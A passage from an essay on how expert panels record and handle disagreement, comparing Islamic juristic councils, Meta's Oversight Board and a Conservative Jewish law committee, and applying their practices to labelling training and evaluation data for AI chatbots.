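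A developer can apply the rule to independent ratings or, as NIH did, to a text that the experts negotiate together. Negotiation can save material that a comparison of ratings would discard. The 1997 panel split over recommending mammograms, but all its members agreed that women should receive information about the benefits and risks. A similar panel could therefore reward a chatbot for explaining both to a 45-year-old user and leave the chatbot's recommendation unscored. Borrowing from the IPCC, it could also agree to label replies by how they treat the dispute itself, using a criterion such as "the reply explains that experts disagree and why".

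The rule's effect depends heavily on the size of the panel. Suppose 80% of a profession would approve a certain reply and 20% would reject it. If the developer picks n experts at random and they judge independently, the chance that they all agree is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ.

| Experts on the panel | Chance of unanimity when the profession splits 80 to 20 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 12 | 7% |

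Two or three experts commonly judge each answer, and with so few, more than half of such disputed items would pass as agreed. With two experts, about one in 17 of the items labeled "agreed" would carry the minority's verdict. A panel the size of NIH's would reveal nearly all the disputes, but few developers could afford 12 specialists for every item. They could reserve large panels for setting a rubric's criteria and use smaller ones to apply them.

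Dropping an item also does not prevent the same question from coming up when the model is used. Suppose that Expert A approves any reply that refers the user to a professional, while Expert C also requires an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. They disagree only about replies with a referral but no reminder, so the developer removes those. A reward model could then fit all the remaining labels perfectly by learning either expert's standard, so its scores for the disputed replies would depend on incidental details of training. A test built only from agreed items would not show which standard it had learned.

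## Ruling by majority and recording dissent: Islamic juristic councils and Meta's Oversight Board

### The case for a vote

If a developer trains only on items that every expert labels the same way, the disputed items stay unlabelled, though users will still ask about them. Under majority rule, a panel with an odd number of members can label every yes-or-no item. Supporters of voting accept that experts will seldom agree unanimously on a contested normative question and that somebody must still decide it. Voting also stops one stubborn member from blocking a decision until the others weaken the text.

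In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a panel has only two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. The proof supports majority rule as fair to the voters, but it gives no reason to think that the majority is right.

The obvious weakness of majority rule is that a bare majority produces the same verdict as a unanimous panel. One member changing sides would reverse a five-to-four ruling, while reversing a nine-to-nothing ruling would take five. Institutions can correct for this by publishing a dissent record, which lists how many members disagreed, who they were and why. Islamic juristic councils and Meta's Oversight Board both publish some of this information, but they leave out different parts.

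### Why jurists began to rule in councils

Sunni Islam has no central authority that settles new legal questions for everyone. Qualified jurists answer them by ijtihad, independent reasoning that draws on the Quran, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and actions, and established legal methods. A jurist's answer, called a fatwa, guides the person who asked but is not legally binding.

*Collective Ijtihad* (Othman, 2024) defines the practice as the effort of a group of jurists to reach "probable knowledge" of a ruling by consulting one another. The first two caliphs, Abu Bakr and Umar, worked in a similar way. When they found no answer in the Quran or the Prophet's practice, they called together his companions and followed their consensus or the majority opinion of those present. The companions later dispersed across a growing empire, and ijtihad became mostly the work of individuals.

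Egypt revived the group method in 1961 by founding the Islamic Research Academy. The Mecca-based Muslim World League set up its Islamic Fiqh Council in 1977 (fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence). In 1981 the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states, decided to create the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah. The European Council for Fatwa and Research followed in 1997, with a focus on Muslims living as minorities.

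Othman gives two main reasons for this revival. New questions about medicine and finance required knowledge that few jurists had, since most had studied only religious subjects. Unqualified people were also issuing fatwas, and governments and others were using fatwas for political ends. Ghaly (2015), in *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis*, cites the Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa, who argued that individual ijtihad had once been necessary but had become potentially harmful. Jurists, including many who sat on the councils, nevertheless continued to publish their own opinions.

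### Can a majority bind everyone else?

Classical jurists treated ijma, the consensus of qualified jurists, as binding. According to Othman, the mainstream view was that disagreement by even one competent jurist prevented ijma. Others held that a majority was enough, or that it at least made a ruling more probable, though not certain.

Some contemporary scholars revive the majority view by arguing that complete agreement never happened. They say that early Muslims who reported a consensus meant only that the companions who were present had agreed. Complete agreement would be no easier to establish today, because jurists have no settled test of who is qualified, some qualified people are little known, and any of them may later change their mind. These scholars therefore regard a council's majority opinion as the only feasible ijma.

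Others place a council's ruling between an individual opinion and ijma. They give it more weight than one jurist's view because several people have examined the question, but they leave it open to challenge. This view gives a council the best reason to publish dissent, because if a ruling is only probably correct, readers need to know how strongly the council supported it. A council that claimed its majority was a binding consensus would undermine that claim by naming competent jurists who disagreed.

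On the strict mainstream view, even a unanimous council vote in Jeddah or Mecca would not be ijma, because qualified jurists who did not take part might disagree.

### Is one jurist right, or all of them?

Classical jurists also disagreed about whether every legal question has one correct ruling. One group, the mukhatti'a, held that in God's sight it does, and that a jurist who misses it has made an honest mistake. They cited a saying of the Prophet that a judge who reasons carefully earns two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong.

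Their opponents, the musawwiba, held that every qualified jurist is right on questions that no decisive text settles. The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) defended this position. He argued that God has not fixed one ruling in advance on such questions, so the right ruling for each jurist is the one they judge most probable after careful reasoning.

The two positions give different reasons for counting votes. If one answer is correct, a vote can help to find it. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that when each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter. With two possible answers and jurists who are each right 60% of the time, the results are:

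| Jurists voting | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 9 | 73% |

The gain shrinks if the jurists share teachers and textbooks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each jurist is right only 40% of the time, a larger panel is wrong more often, and a majority of nine jurists reaches the right answer in 27% of cases.

For the musawwiba, this calculation has no meaning on an open question, because there is no single answer for the majority to find. They could still want a vote, since a court or a bank may need one rule that everyone can follow. But they would regard a recorded dissent as a sound ruling that got fewer votes, while the mukhatti'a would regard it as a view that may turn out to be the correct answer.

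### How the councils vote and what they publish

The statute of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2020) sets out who may vote and how votes are decided. Each member state nominates one jurist, and the Academy may add others, up to a third of the total. Outside experts may join the discussion but cannot vote. More than half the active members must attend, and a simple majority of votes cast decides most questions. If the vote is tied, the chair's side wins.

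A resolution can therefore pass with the support of a fairly small part of the membership. If the Academy had 80 active members, 41 could hold a valid meeting and 21 of them could pass a resolution. Abstentions would lower that number further. Readers would need the vote count to tell such a resolution from one that all 80 members supported, but the statute does not require the Academy to publish the count.

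The statute also does not require the Academy to print dissents with its resolutions. The secretariat must keep minutes, and the president's foreword to the resolutions published by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2024) notes that the discussions appear in a separate series. Researchers can look there for objections, but someone who reads only the collected resolutions will find a statement in another foreword that the recognised schools of Islamic law agreed on them.

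One membership rule in the Academy's statute could discourage dissent. The Academy's leaders may propose removing a member who publishes an opinion "weakening the Islamic position" on matters of general concern to Muslims, unless the member retracts it or apologises. Removal requires a two-thirds vote. The rule does not mention ordinary legal disagreement, but its wording is broad enough that a cautious member might fear it applies.

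The Academy can also put off a decision. In 1985 it postponed a ruling on life-support machines and decided the question the following year.

The European Council for Fatwa and Research issues fatwas by consensus where possible and otherwise by absolute majority, according to Fatwa Committee UK, its British branch. A member who objects may record a reservation. Members may also issue their own fatwas, so an outvoted member can still give different advice, provided they do not use the council's letterhead or mention their role in it.

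In practice, members have found the right to dissent harder to use. Caeiro's *The making of the fatwa* describes four of the council's sessions between 2002 and 2004. Members rarely voted. They read drafts aloud, argued over them and dropped or changed passages until most objections had been met. They believed a fatwa had more authority the closer it came to general consensus, so they discouraged one another from attaching dissents.

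The practice had already caused a serious dispute over whether Muslims in Europe could buy a house with an interest-bearing mortgage. Islamic law forbids interest, but the council allowed such loans under certain conditions. Three of its scholars wrote a dissenting opinion, and they resigned when the council's leaders failed to attach it to the published fatwa. Readers of the fatwa therefore could not see the arguments against it.

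When agreement seemed unlikely, the council usually postponed its decision. Caeiro reports that members adjourned some questions once or twice, including how to define terrorism and whether a woman who converts to Islam remains married to a non-Muslim husband. They indefinitely postponed a ruling on meat from animals slaughtered by non-Muslims. Sometimes the leadership instead answered the questioner with an existing fatwa by one prominent member, which the council as a whole had not endorsed.

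The search for wording that everyone could accept also affected the content of the council's fatwas. Caeiro found that they often avoided a clear yes or no and sometimes missed the point of the question. A council that voted and published its dissents could write a clearer main text, because objectors could put their reservations in the dissents.

The remaining two councils have published rulings with dissents attached. The Muslim World League's page *Islamic Fiqh Council* describes the council's aims and methods but not its voting rules. A ruling on insurance from the council's first session has a single member's dissent attached. In 1973, the Saudi Council of Senior Scholars, whose members the king appoints, considered whether a husband who pronounces divorce three times in a single statement has divorced his wife once or three times. If it counts as three, the couple cannot simply reconcile.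 The majority counted three, while a minority that included Abdulaziz ibn Baz counted one and had its reasons printed with the decision. Ibn Baz later became Grand Mufti, Saudi Arabia's highest religious official, and continued to give the minority's answer.

### One vote against: the ruling on insurance

In 1978 the Muslim World League's council ruled that commercial insurance was forbidden, mainly because neither side knows how much it will pay or receive when it signs the contract. A customer might pay premiums for decades and get nothing back, or pay once and receive a large payout. The council considered this too close to gambling and also objected that the contracts involved interest. It permitted cooperative insurance, in which members pay into a common fund to help whoever suffers a loss and nobody aims to make a profit.

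Al-Zarqa, the jurist who had argued for replacing individual ijtihad with collective ijtihad, was the only recorded dissenter, and the published ruling includes his dissent under his name. He rejected the distinction between commercial and cooperative insurance, arguing that all insurance is an organised way for people to share the cost of misfortune and is permissible in itself. In other writings he added that customers receive something definite for their premiums, namely security, even if they never make a claim.

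A reader can work out the dispute from these two texts. Al-Zarqa and the majority could agree on how an insurance company operates and how often it pays claims. They disagreed over whether security is something a person can buy, and whether sharing risk is still cooperation when a company profits from it. Better statistics about claims would not settle either point. If the record had shown only that one member voted against, readers would have known that the ruling had strong support, but they would not have seen the argument Muslims who wanted to buy insurance most needed to consider.

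### A jurist who changed his mind

Some disagreements disappear once the panel gets its facts right. Ghaly describes an October 1989 seminar on organ transplants held by the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, a Kuwaiti body that brings doctors and jurists together. The Jordanian jurist Muhammad al-Ashqar had submitted a paper arguing that Islamic law permits testicle transplants.

The usual objection to testicle transplants is that the recipient's wife would conceive with the donor's sperm, confusing the child's lineage, which Islamic law forbids. Al-Ashqar replied that a transplanted organ belongs to the recipient because it is attached to his body, his brain controls it, and he feels the pain if something goes wrong, while the donor might even be dead. He concluded that the sperm would come from the recipient, who would be the child's father both genetically and in law.

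About ten doctors and other scientists explained why the genetic part of this was wrong. The cells that produce sperm form in the donor's own body during the first weeks of embryonic life, and they continue to produce the donor's sperm after a transplant. Al-Ashqar asked whether surgeons could empty the testicles of sperm beforehand. The scientists said this would not help because the same cells would produce more. They repeated each point in different words and checked that he had understood before moving on.

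Al-Ashqar withdrew the ruling in a postscript to his paper. He wrote that the doctors had convinced him that the child would not come from the recipient's sperm, so a transplant done to have children was not permissible. The seminar adopted this position, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy did the same in March 1990.

Al-Ashqar was under some pressure to retract, because Mukhtar al-Sallami, a former mufti of Tunisia, had proposed that he change his opinion or have the paper left out of the published proceedings. But al-Ashqar's questions and the reason he gave suggest that the biology did persuade him. A vote before the discussion would have recorded a legal disagreement when the immediate problem was a mistake about sperm cells.

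The correction settled the matter only because the jurists already agreed that lineage follows the man whose cells produce the sperm. A jurist who believed that lineage should follow the recipient of the organ could have accepted everything the doctors said and still permitted the operation.

The same organisation had held a seminar in 1985 on when human life begins. The gynaecologist Hassan Hathout said it begins at conception, and the neurologist Mukhtar al-Mahdi said it begins in the twelfth week, when the brain starts to function. Both doctors knew how an embryo develops, but they disagreed about which stage of development mattered.

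A panel can apply this distinction by having members write down the facts their verdicts depend on and ask specialists to check those facts before the vote. Any remaining split is then more likely to reflect legitimate disagreement, and the dissent record will contain fewer objections that a specialist could have answered quickly.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, judge each case against Meta's rules and international human rights standards.

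A five-member panel hears a standard case. Under the Board's charter, the members should try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a majority can decide. The panel drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole Board must approve before publication. Meta must then carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the Board's wider policy recommendations.

Oversight Board members who disagree with a decision can have their views included in it. The Board does not reveal who sat on the panel, so its decisions attribute these views to "a minority", usually without giving the number of members on each side.

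In April 2025 the Board decided a case about two videos posted in the United States. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a girls' race. The captions referred to the transgender woman and girl as male. Meta had left both posts up, and a majority of the Board agreed. The majority reasoned that access to bathrooms and sports is a matter of public debate, so Meta should need strong grounds to suppress speech about it. They did not find that the posts were likely to incite imminent violence, or that removing them would do enough to protect transgender people. A minority thought Meta should have removed the posts because of the harm they could do to a vulnerable group.

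Members had divided over a similar question in 2021, in a case about a Dutch video featuring Zwarte Piet, a Christmas character often portrayed in blackface. That time the majority upheld Meta's decision to remove the post because they thought allowing such images to accumulate would create a discriminatory environment for Black people. A minority saw too little evidence linking this post to harm. The two majorities reached opposite results, but the published reasons show that in both cases members had to decide how much evidence of harm a company needs before it removes a post.

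Because the Board does not name dissenters, readers cannot tell whether the same members dissented in both cases. A member who always demands strong proof of harm may have been in the minority in 2021 and in the majority in 2025, or members may have split differently in the two cases. Anonymity lets members disagree on subjects like these without becoming targets of abuse. The missing vote count is harder to justify, because the Board could publish it without identifying anyone.

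| Body | How it decides | What readers can learn about dissent |
|---|---|---|
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Majority of votes cast; the chair's side wins a tie | Discussions appear in a separate series; the statute has no rule on printing dissents |
| Muslim World League's council | By majority in the 1978 insurance ruling | That ruling includes the dissenter's name and reasons |
| Saudi Council of Senior Scholars | By majority in the 1973 divorce ruling | That ruling includes the minority's reasons |
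| European Council for Fatwa and Research | Consensus if possible, otherwise an absolute majority | Members may record reservations, but colleagues discouraged them from attaching dissents |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Reasons, but no names and usually no vote count |

Someone who disagrees with a fatwa can usually consult another scholar, but a Facebook user has no such choice, because a post is either available or it is not. A chatbot that gives everyone a panel majority's answer is closer to Facebook in this respect, so developers who use majority verdicts have more reason than the fiqh councils to keep track of the people they overrule.

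### Storing the dissent with the label

The equivalent rule for AI is to use the majority verdict as the label and store the dissents in the same dataset. Every item gets a label, including those that a consensus rule would discard. In Bentley and colleagues' study of a suicide-risk test, this would mean keeping the majority ratings and marking the items on which the clinicians split. The evaluation could then report separate scores for the unanimous and split items. A low score on the unanimous items would be a clearer sign of a problem with the chatbot than a low score on the split ones.

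Developers also have to decide what the experts vote on. Suppose that three experts agree that a reply is acceptable only if it both refers the user to a professional and makes clear that the user is talking to an AI. They then judge a particular reply:

| | Adequate referral? | Clear that it is an AI? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
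| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply passes if the developer takes the majority on each criterion and combines the results, but fails by two votes to one if the experts vote on the reply as a whole. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same judges can reach different results by voting on each issue in a case and by voting on the outcome. It can arise whenever a developer turns a panel's judgments into a rubric. The developer should choose between the two methods before seeing the votes, and store the votes on each criterion as well as the final verdicts.

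A developer could combine features of these institutions by withholding experts' names to protect them, as the Oversight Board does, but giving each expert a permanent code. The record would then show whether the same person is repeatedly outvoted. Suppose a third psychiatrist had sided with Expert A on all 163 replies where Jafari and colleagues found Expert C stricter about disclaimers. Without the codes, these would look like separate disagreements, and the developer couldn't see that one consistent standard had lost every vote.

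The record should also include the experts' reasons, in enough detail to separate disputed facts from disputed standards. If a dissent rests on a factual claim, the developer can have the claim checked and ask the panel to vote again, just as al-Ashqar reconsidered after hearing the doctors' explanation. If it rests on a standard, the developer can keep the majority label and save the objection for later. For example, if the developer later decides that its chatbot must always remind users that it is an AI, it could find the replies that Expert C marked down for lacking a reminder and relabel them without convening a new panel.

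## Letting several rulings stand: a Jewish law committee and tests with more than one right answer

### Why allow more than one answer

The developer can read the minority's view in a dissent record, but users still receive only the majority's answer. People who would let several rulings stand object to this on two grounds.

The first is accuracy. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists would open a reply with the crisis line and 40% would open with a question. A developer who labels one reply right and the other wrong misreports what psychiatrists think. The second is that the choice may belong to the user. A 45-year-old woman has to live with her decision about mammograms, so if competent doctors disagree about whether the small benefit outweighs the frequent false alarms, she has a good claim to decide for herself.

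The argument from accuracy applies to every contested normative question, while the argument from choice is strongest when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing. Both arguments hold as long as nobody can show which of the remaining answers is wrong. They don't depend on the view, which Muslim jurists dispute, that every competent jurist is right.

Neither argument settles which answers to allow. An institution gives no guidance if it accepts every opinion, so it needs a rule for accepting some and rejecting others.

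### Six votes out of 25

Conservative Judaism treats Jewish law, or halakhah, as binding but open to development. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards dates from 1927 and belongs to the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis. Twenty-five rabbis are voting members, and five lay representatives and a cantor take part without a vote. When a rabbi or a body within the movement sends in a question, members write reasoned answers called responsa. Subcommittees discuss these, and the full committee then hears them, usually at two meetings.

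A responsum that receives six votes becomes an official position of the movement, even if the other 19 members oppose it. Members can attach a dissent to a paper, but the dissent has no official status. An outvoted member who wants their view to be official can write a rival paper and find five colleagues to support it. Each local rabbi then considers the official positions and decides for their own community.

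*A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS* (Tucker, 1993) is the fullest defence of this arrangement, written by a rabbi who later lost a vote under it. Tucker says the threshold exists because the committee should gather opinion around particular rulings, not just publish what each member thinks. A rabbi may reject every official position but cannot then claim the committee's backing. The exceptions are a few binding Standards of Rabbinic Practice, which the committee proposes and the Assembly's convention enacts. They mostly concern matters such as conversion, where one rabbi's decision has to hold in other communities.

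Tucker describes two readings of majority rule in Jewish law. In the first, God guides the majority of a rabbinic court to the right answer, so dissent must stop after the vote. In the second, God has left the answer open, and a majority is only the best available approximation. Tucker supports the second reading with a passage from the Palestinian Talmud in which Moses asks God for the law. God tells him to follow the majority, so that people can interpret the Torah in 49 ways on one side and 49 on the other. Under this reading, a rabbi who has studied the question and disagrees with the majority still has a reason to follow their own conclusion.

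Since 1985 the committee has not called its papers "majority" or "minority" opinions. This protects the local rabbi's freedom, but it conflicts with the argument from accuracy. A reader who learns only that two positions are official cannot tell that one had 20 votes and the other six.

Even optional rulings put pressure on people who reject them. At the Assembly's 1976 convention, rabbis unhappy with the committee's liberal decisions proposed dissolving it. They argued that the committee weakened the authority of all rabbis, including those who agreed with it. They wanted a panel that would answer only the rabbi who asked and publish nothing authoritative. The convention rejected the proposal.

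### The vote of December 2006

In 1992 the committee agreed that Conservative rabbis would not perform commitment ceremonies for same-sex couples and that the movement's seminaries would not admit openly gay students. The movement's leaders asked it to reconsider in 2003. On 6 December 2006, after several years of study, the committee voted on five papers. Nevins, one of the writers, published an account in *Living Law* the next day (Nevins, 2006).

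Daniel Nevins, Elliot Dorff and Avram Reisner argued that the Bible itself forbids only anal intercourse between men and that later rabbis added the wider prohibitions. The Talmud sometimes allows human dignity to override a rule. The three rabbis used this principle to suspend the later prohibitions for people whose only alternative was celibacy. Their paper permitted commitment ceremonies and the ordination of gay and lesbian rabbis but kept the biblical ban.

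Joel Roth defended the existing policy, arguing that the biblical prohibition was broader and that, even if it was not, human dignity could not justify a permanent change. Leonard Levy's paper supported much the same policy. The news agency JTA described the paper as calling for "reparative therapy", treatment intended to change a person's sexual orientation. Nevins considered that description too sweeping, since Levy accepted that most people might never change but wanted to offer treatment to the few who might.

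The other two papers went further than the one by Nevins and colleagues. Myron Geller, Robert Fine and David Fine argued that the biblical ban covered only uncommitted relationships. Gordon Tucker, who had defended the committee's structure in 1993, argued that the law must not be immoral and that the ethical values in Jewish narrative should guide it on this question.

| Paper | What it would do | Votes | Votes needed | Result |
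|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorff, Nevins and Reisner | Permit ceremonies and ordination, keep the biblical ban | 13 | 6 | Official |
| Roth | Keep the existing policy | 13 | 6 | Official |
| Levy | Keep the existing policy, offer therapy to some | 6 | 6 | Official |
| Geller, Fine and Fine | Remove all the barriers | 7 | 13 | Refused |
| Tucker | Remove all the barriers | 7 | 13 | Refused |

The two leading papers contradicted each other and received 26 votes between them from 25 rabbis, so one rabbi must have voted for both. Nevins had the impression that this rabbi wanted the movement to support both positions equally instead of arguing over which was the majority view.

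The last two papers failed because a majority of the committee classed them as takkanot, enactments that change the law instead of interpreting it. According to JTA, takkanot needed an absolute majority. Near the end, some members tried to have all the papers accepted without prejudice. The attempt failed when it became clear that none of the new papers would then be official, leaving only those from 1992.

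After the votes, Roth, Levy, Mayer Rabinowitz and Joseph Prouser resigned from the committee. Two of them had written papers that had just become official. Roth said that the legal reasoning in the permissive paper was outside acceptable halakhic bounds. The committee's chairman, Kassel Abelson, replied to such criticism in general terms, telling reporters that no single position could speak to the whole movement and that local rabbis had always been able to choose. The decision did not require any rabbi to change their practice.

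### How the rules settled what was legitimate

Slightly different rules would have produced different official positions from the same votes. With a threshold of seven, Levy's paper would have failed. If every paper had needed six votes, all five would have passed. If the committee had allowed only one winner, it would have had a tie. Under the actual rules, Levy's paper received official status and Tucker's did not, although Tucker's got one more vote.

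The committee probably needs some distinction between interpretation and enactment, because otherwise six members could repeal any law they liked. But the majority decides which papers count as enactments, so it can exclude a minority position that has enough votes to pass. Members also disagreed about where interpretation ends. Nevins thought that the two rejected papers did not follow the form of reasoning from precedent, although he did not vote to class them as enactments. Roth made a similar complaint about the paper Nevins had co-written. Only the complaint against the rejected papers succeeded, because more members shared it.

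A vote threshold also doesn't check facts. In 2004 the committee heard from Abba Borowich, an Orthodox psychiatrist who had practised reparative therapy for nearly 30 years before concluding that it did not work and made patients suffer more. Whether such therapy works is a question for medical evidence, and medical bodies have since rejected it. A paper that recommended offering the therapy still became an official position with six votes. A panel that borrows the committee's rule therefore needs to check facts before voting, just as a panel that rules by majority does.

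### Naming the school in the question

Developers of AI tests face a version of the committee's problem when they write an answer key. One solution is to state in the question whose answer they want. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) does this for Islamic law. An expert in the field drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts, which cover seven Sunni and Shia schools and about 1,200 years. The researchers turned the questions and answers into 718 test items.

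A typical prompt names the book, its author and the school. In one item, the model must give the conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa set for a forward sale, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The manual lists six. A model that gives another school's conditions is marked wrong, even though a follower of that school would consider them correct. Naming the source turns a disputed legal question into a factual one about what a particular jurist taught.

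Nine models took the test, and another model graded their answers. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-5 got the most answers fully correct (67.65%) and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got the fewest (30.96%). Two experts independently checked 140 answers and agreed fairly well (0.73 on kappa, a statistic similar to alpha).

The design does not test how a model responds when the user doesn't name a school, and many users won't. Only five items ask for a comparison between schools. GPT-5 answered one of the five correctly (20%) without worked examples and three (60%) with them.

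### Accepting any recognised ruling

An answer key can also list several rulings. Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 questions from fatwas on 13 websites for *SAHM*, a test of Arabic financial reasoning. They found a significant dispute in 289 of these questions (14.4%), meaning that recognised schools reach materially different rulings, such as permitted and forbidden. The share was 22% for questions about zakat (obligatory almsgiving) and 8% for questions about interest.

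Elbadry and colleagues say that their reference answers to disputed questions present the valid alternatives and that their rubric accepts any legitimate ruling. The rubric they print is narrower, awarding up to four of the ten points for giving the same central ruling as the reference answer and requiring the grader to flag any answer that contradicts it. It has no instruction to accept a legitimate ruling that the reference answer leaves out, so the test allows for disagreement only as far as each reference answer does. In the multiple-choice version, each question has only one correct option.

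The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 9.16 out of 10 on the open-ended fatwa questions, and GPT-5 averaged 8.05. To check whether legitimate alternatives had been marked down, the researchers examined 500 wrong answers from across the benchmark and found real errors, such as wrong rulings and invented evidence. The annotators compared the answers with the same references, which weakens this check. If a reference omitted a school's position, they could have mistaken that position for an error. Separate scores for the 289 disputed questions would have been more informative.

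### Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 moral dilemmas without listing correct conclusions. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI must act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, which contain 23,018 criteria in total, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria reward a model for things such as noticing who is affected, weighing considerations against each other and explaining what each option would involve.

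To test whether the rubrics favoured one conclusion, the researchers had one group of experts write a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned side of each of 30 dilemmas. A second group argued for the opposite side. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That result is encouraging, but random assignment would keep the two groups' averages close even if every rubric strongly favoured one side, because each group would get the favoured side in about half the dilemmas. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would show whether individual rubrics lean to one side.

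A separate part of the test, with 150 scenarios, names an ethical theory and grades the model's reasoning within it. Models averaged about 65% on Kant's ethics of duty and on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They averaged 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept. The fifth theory was T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject. Models differed widely on virtue ethics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scoring 74.7%. A chatbot that lets users choose a theory could therefore still serve the followers of some theories much worse than others.

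### Contradictory guidance

The most obvious drawback of letting several rulings stand is that people get conflicting instructions. After 2006, a same-sex couple could hold a ceremony in one congregation, then move to a city where the rabbi would refuse to perform one, and both rabbis would be following official positions.

Tucker answers the charge of incoherence with the legal scholar Robert Cover's argument about overlapping state and federal courts in the United States. When many bodies can decide, one is more likely to try a promising new idea, and a bad idea does less damage because the others don't have to adopt it. The movement also keeps binding Standards for questions on which communities need the same answer.

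Cover's argument fits a chatbot less well. A congregation can watch how a neighbour's decision turns out, but a user who gets opposite advice on Monday and Thursday learns only that the chatbot is unreliable. A developer can reduce the problem by having the chatbot say which standard it is applying and keep to it for the rest of the conversation. The developer can also copy the Standards by fixing one answer where a wrong choice could be disastrous. A panel of psychiatrists might allow different opening sentences in a reply about self-harm but forbid any reply from describing methods.

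### Answer-shopping

If several answers are acceptable, users can keep asking until they get the one they want. A chatbot makes this easy, since asking again takes seconds and no one keeps track of the previous answers.

The Rabbinical Assembly tells people to take questions about religious practice to their own rabbi and warns that its published responsa cannot replace that rabbi's opinion. A rabbi who knows the family will notice if it switches principles to get the answer it wants. But members can avoid this check by changing congregations, and a chatbot may have no information about the person asking.

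A bolder reply is that picking the most convenient approved answer is not an abuse, because the argument from choice permits it when each answer is defensible and the user bears the consequences. This works for a woman deciding about her own mammogram, but not when another person has a stake in the answer. When jurists disagree about whether a triple pronouncement of divorce counts once or three times, the husband and wife may prefer different rulings, and a chatbot that lets each of them choose leaves unsettled whether they are still married.

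Shopping can also produce a combination that no expert would approve. Muslim jurists have long discussed a marriage contracted without the bride's guardian and without witnesses at the contract. The Hanafi school allows the first omission and the Maliki school allows the second, but Hanafi jurists would reject this marriage for lack of witnesses, and Maliki jurists for lack of a guardian. To prevent this, a panel should approve complete answers with their conditions attached, so that a model cannot earn a reward by combining the lenient parts of different answers.

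Some models make it easier to shop for a convenient ruling because they accept users' false assumptions. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions with false premises. One asked for the eight conditions Abu Hanifa set for a forward sale, which is two more than he set. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 8% of the false premises, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. The questions tested whether models accept false statements about texts, not whether users can extract a convenient ruling, but a model that accepts two invented conditions would probably also accept a user's claim that some school permits what they want to do.

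### Lists that help nobody

A model trained to respect several views may learn only to recite them. *MoReBench* found a similar tendency in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose reasoning often surveyed the considerations with detachment and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. The two models met 32% and 39% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 68% for GPT-5. These scores are for the models' reasoning before they replied, so the replies may have been more practical.

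The law committee avoids this problem because its list goes to a rabbi, who gives the congregant an answer. A chatbot has to both present the rulings and answer the user. It can ask which school or priority the user follows and answer according to it. If the user has no preference, it can explain what each option would mean in their situation. A person asking whether they owe zakat on their savings needs to know how much they would pay under each ruling, and perhaps that paying the larger amount would satisfy both. A rubric can require this practical detail, so that a bare list of schools does not earn full marks.

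### Rewarding any approved answer

Under the resulting labelling rule, a reply earns a reward only if it gives any answer on the panel's approved list or presents the whole list fairly. A fair presentation includes every approved answer with its main reason and conditions, and adds no positions that the panel rejected.

The panel needs a threshold for adding a view to the list, and small panels cannot set one well. The table shows how often a view would get onto the list if experts were picked at random and each voted for the view they hold.

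| Votes needed | View held by 10% of the profession | View held by 30% of the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | 3% | 22% |
| 6 of 25 | 3% | 81% |

On a panel of three experts, accepting any answer that one expert supports lets in many fringe views, while requiring two supporters usually excludes a position that nearly a third of the profession holds. A panel the size of the law committee is much better at separating fringe views from substantial minority positions, which is another reason to reserve large panels for setting the criteria.

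If all approved answers are rewarded equally, users may still see only one. When Expert A's and Expert C's preferred replies about disclaimers both earn full marks, the model may learn to give everyone whichever is easier to produce. One possible remedy is to train separate reward functions for the two standards. A simpler one is to give a single answer full marks only when the user has indicated a standard, and otherwise to require the reply to mention the alternatives. The evaluation should also record which approved answer the model gave each time, because a model that always gave Expert A's answer could score 100% without ever giving Expert C's.

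## Giving no ruling where experts split: the RAND/UCLA method and abstention

### When a verdict would mislead

Every answer on an approved list has the panel's backing, even if most members voted against it. A panel can also abstain and give no verdict. A patient who hears that an expert panel considers an operation appropriate will assume that the experts as a group judged the benefits to outweigh the harms. If five of the nine thought so and four thought the operation would do more harm than good, the group made no such judgment, and the patient may be having surgery because of one vote.

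The drawback of abstaining is that the patient still has to decide. Abstaining works best when somebody else can take over, such as a doctor who knows the patient, and when a confident wrong answer would do more damage than no answer.

### How a RAND/UCLA panel works

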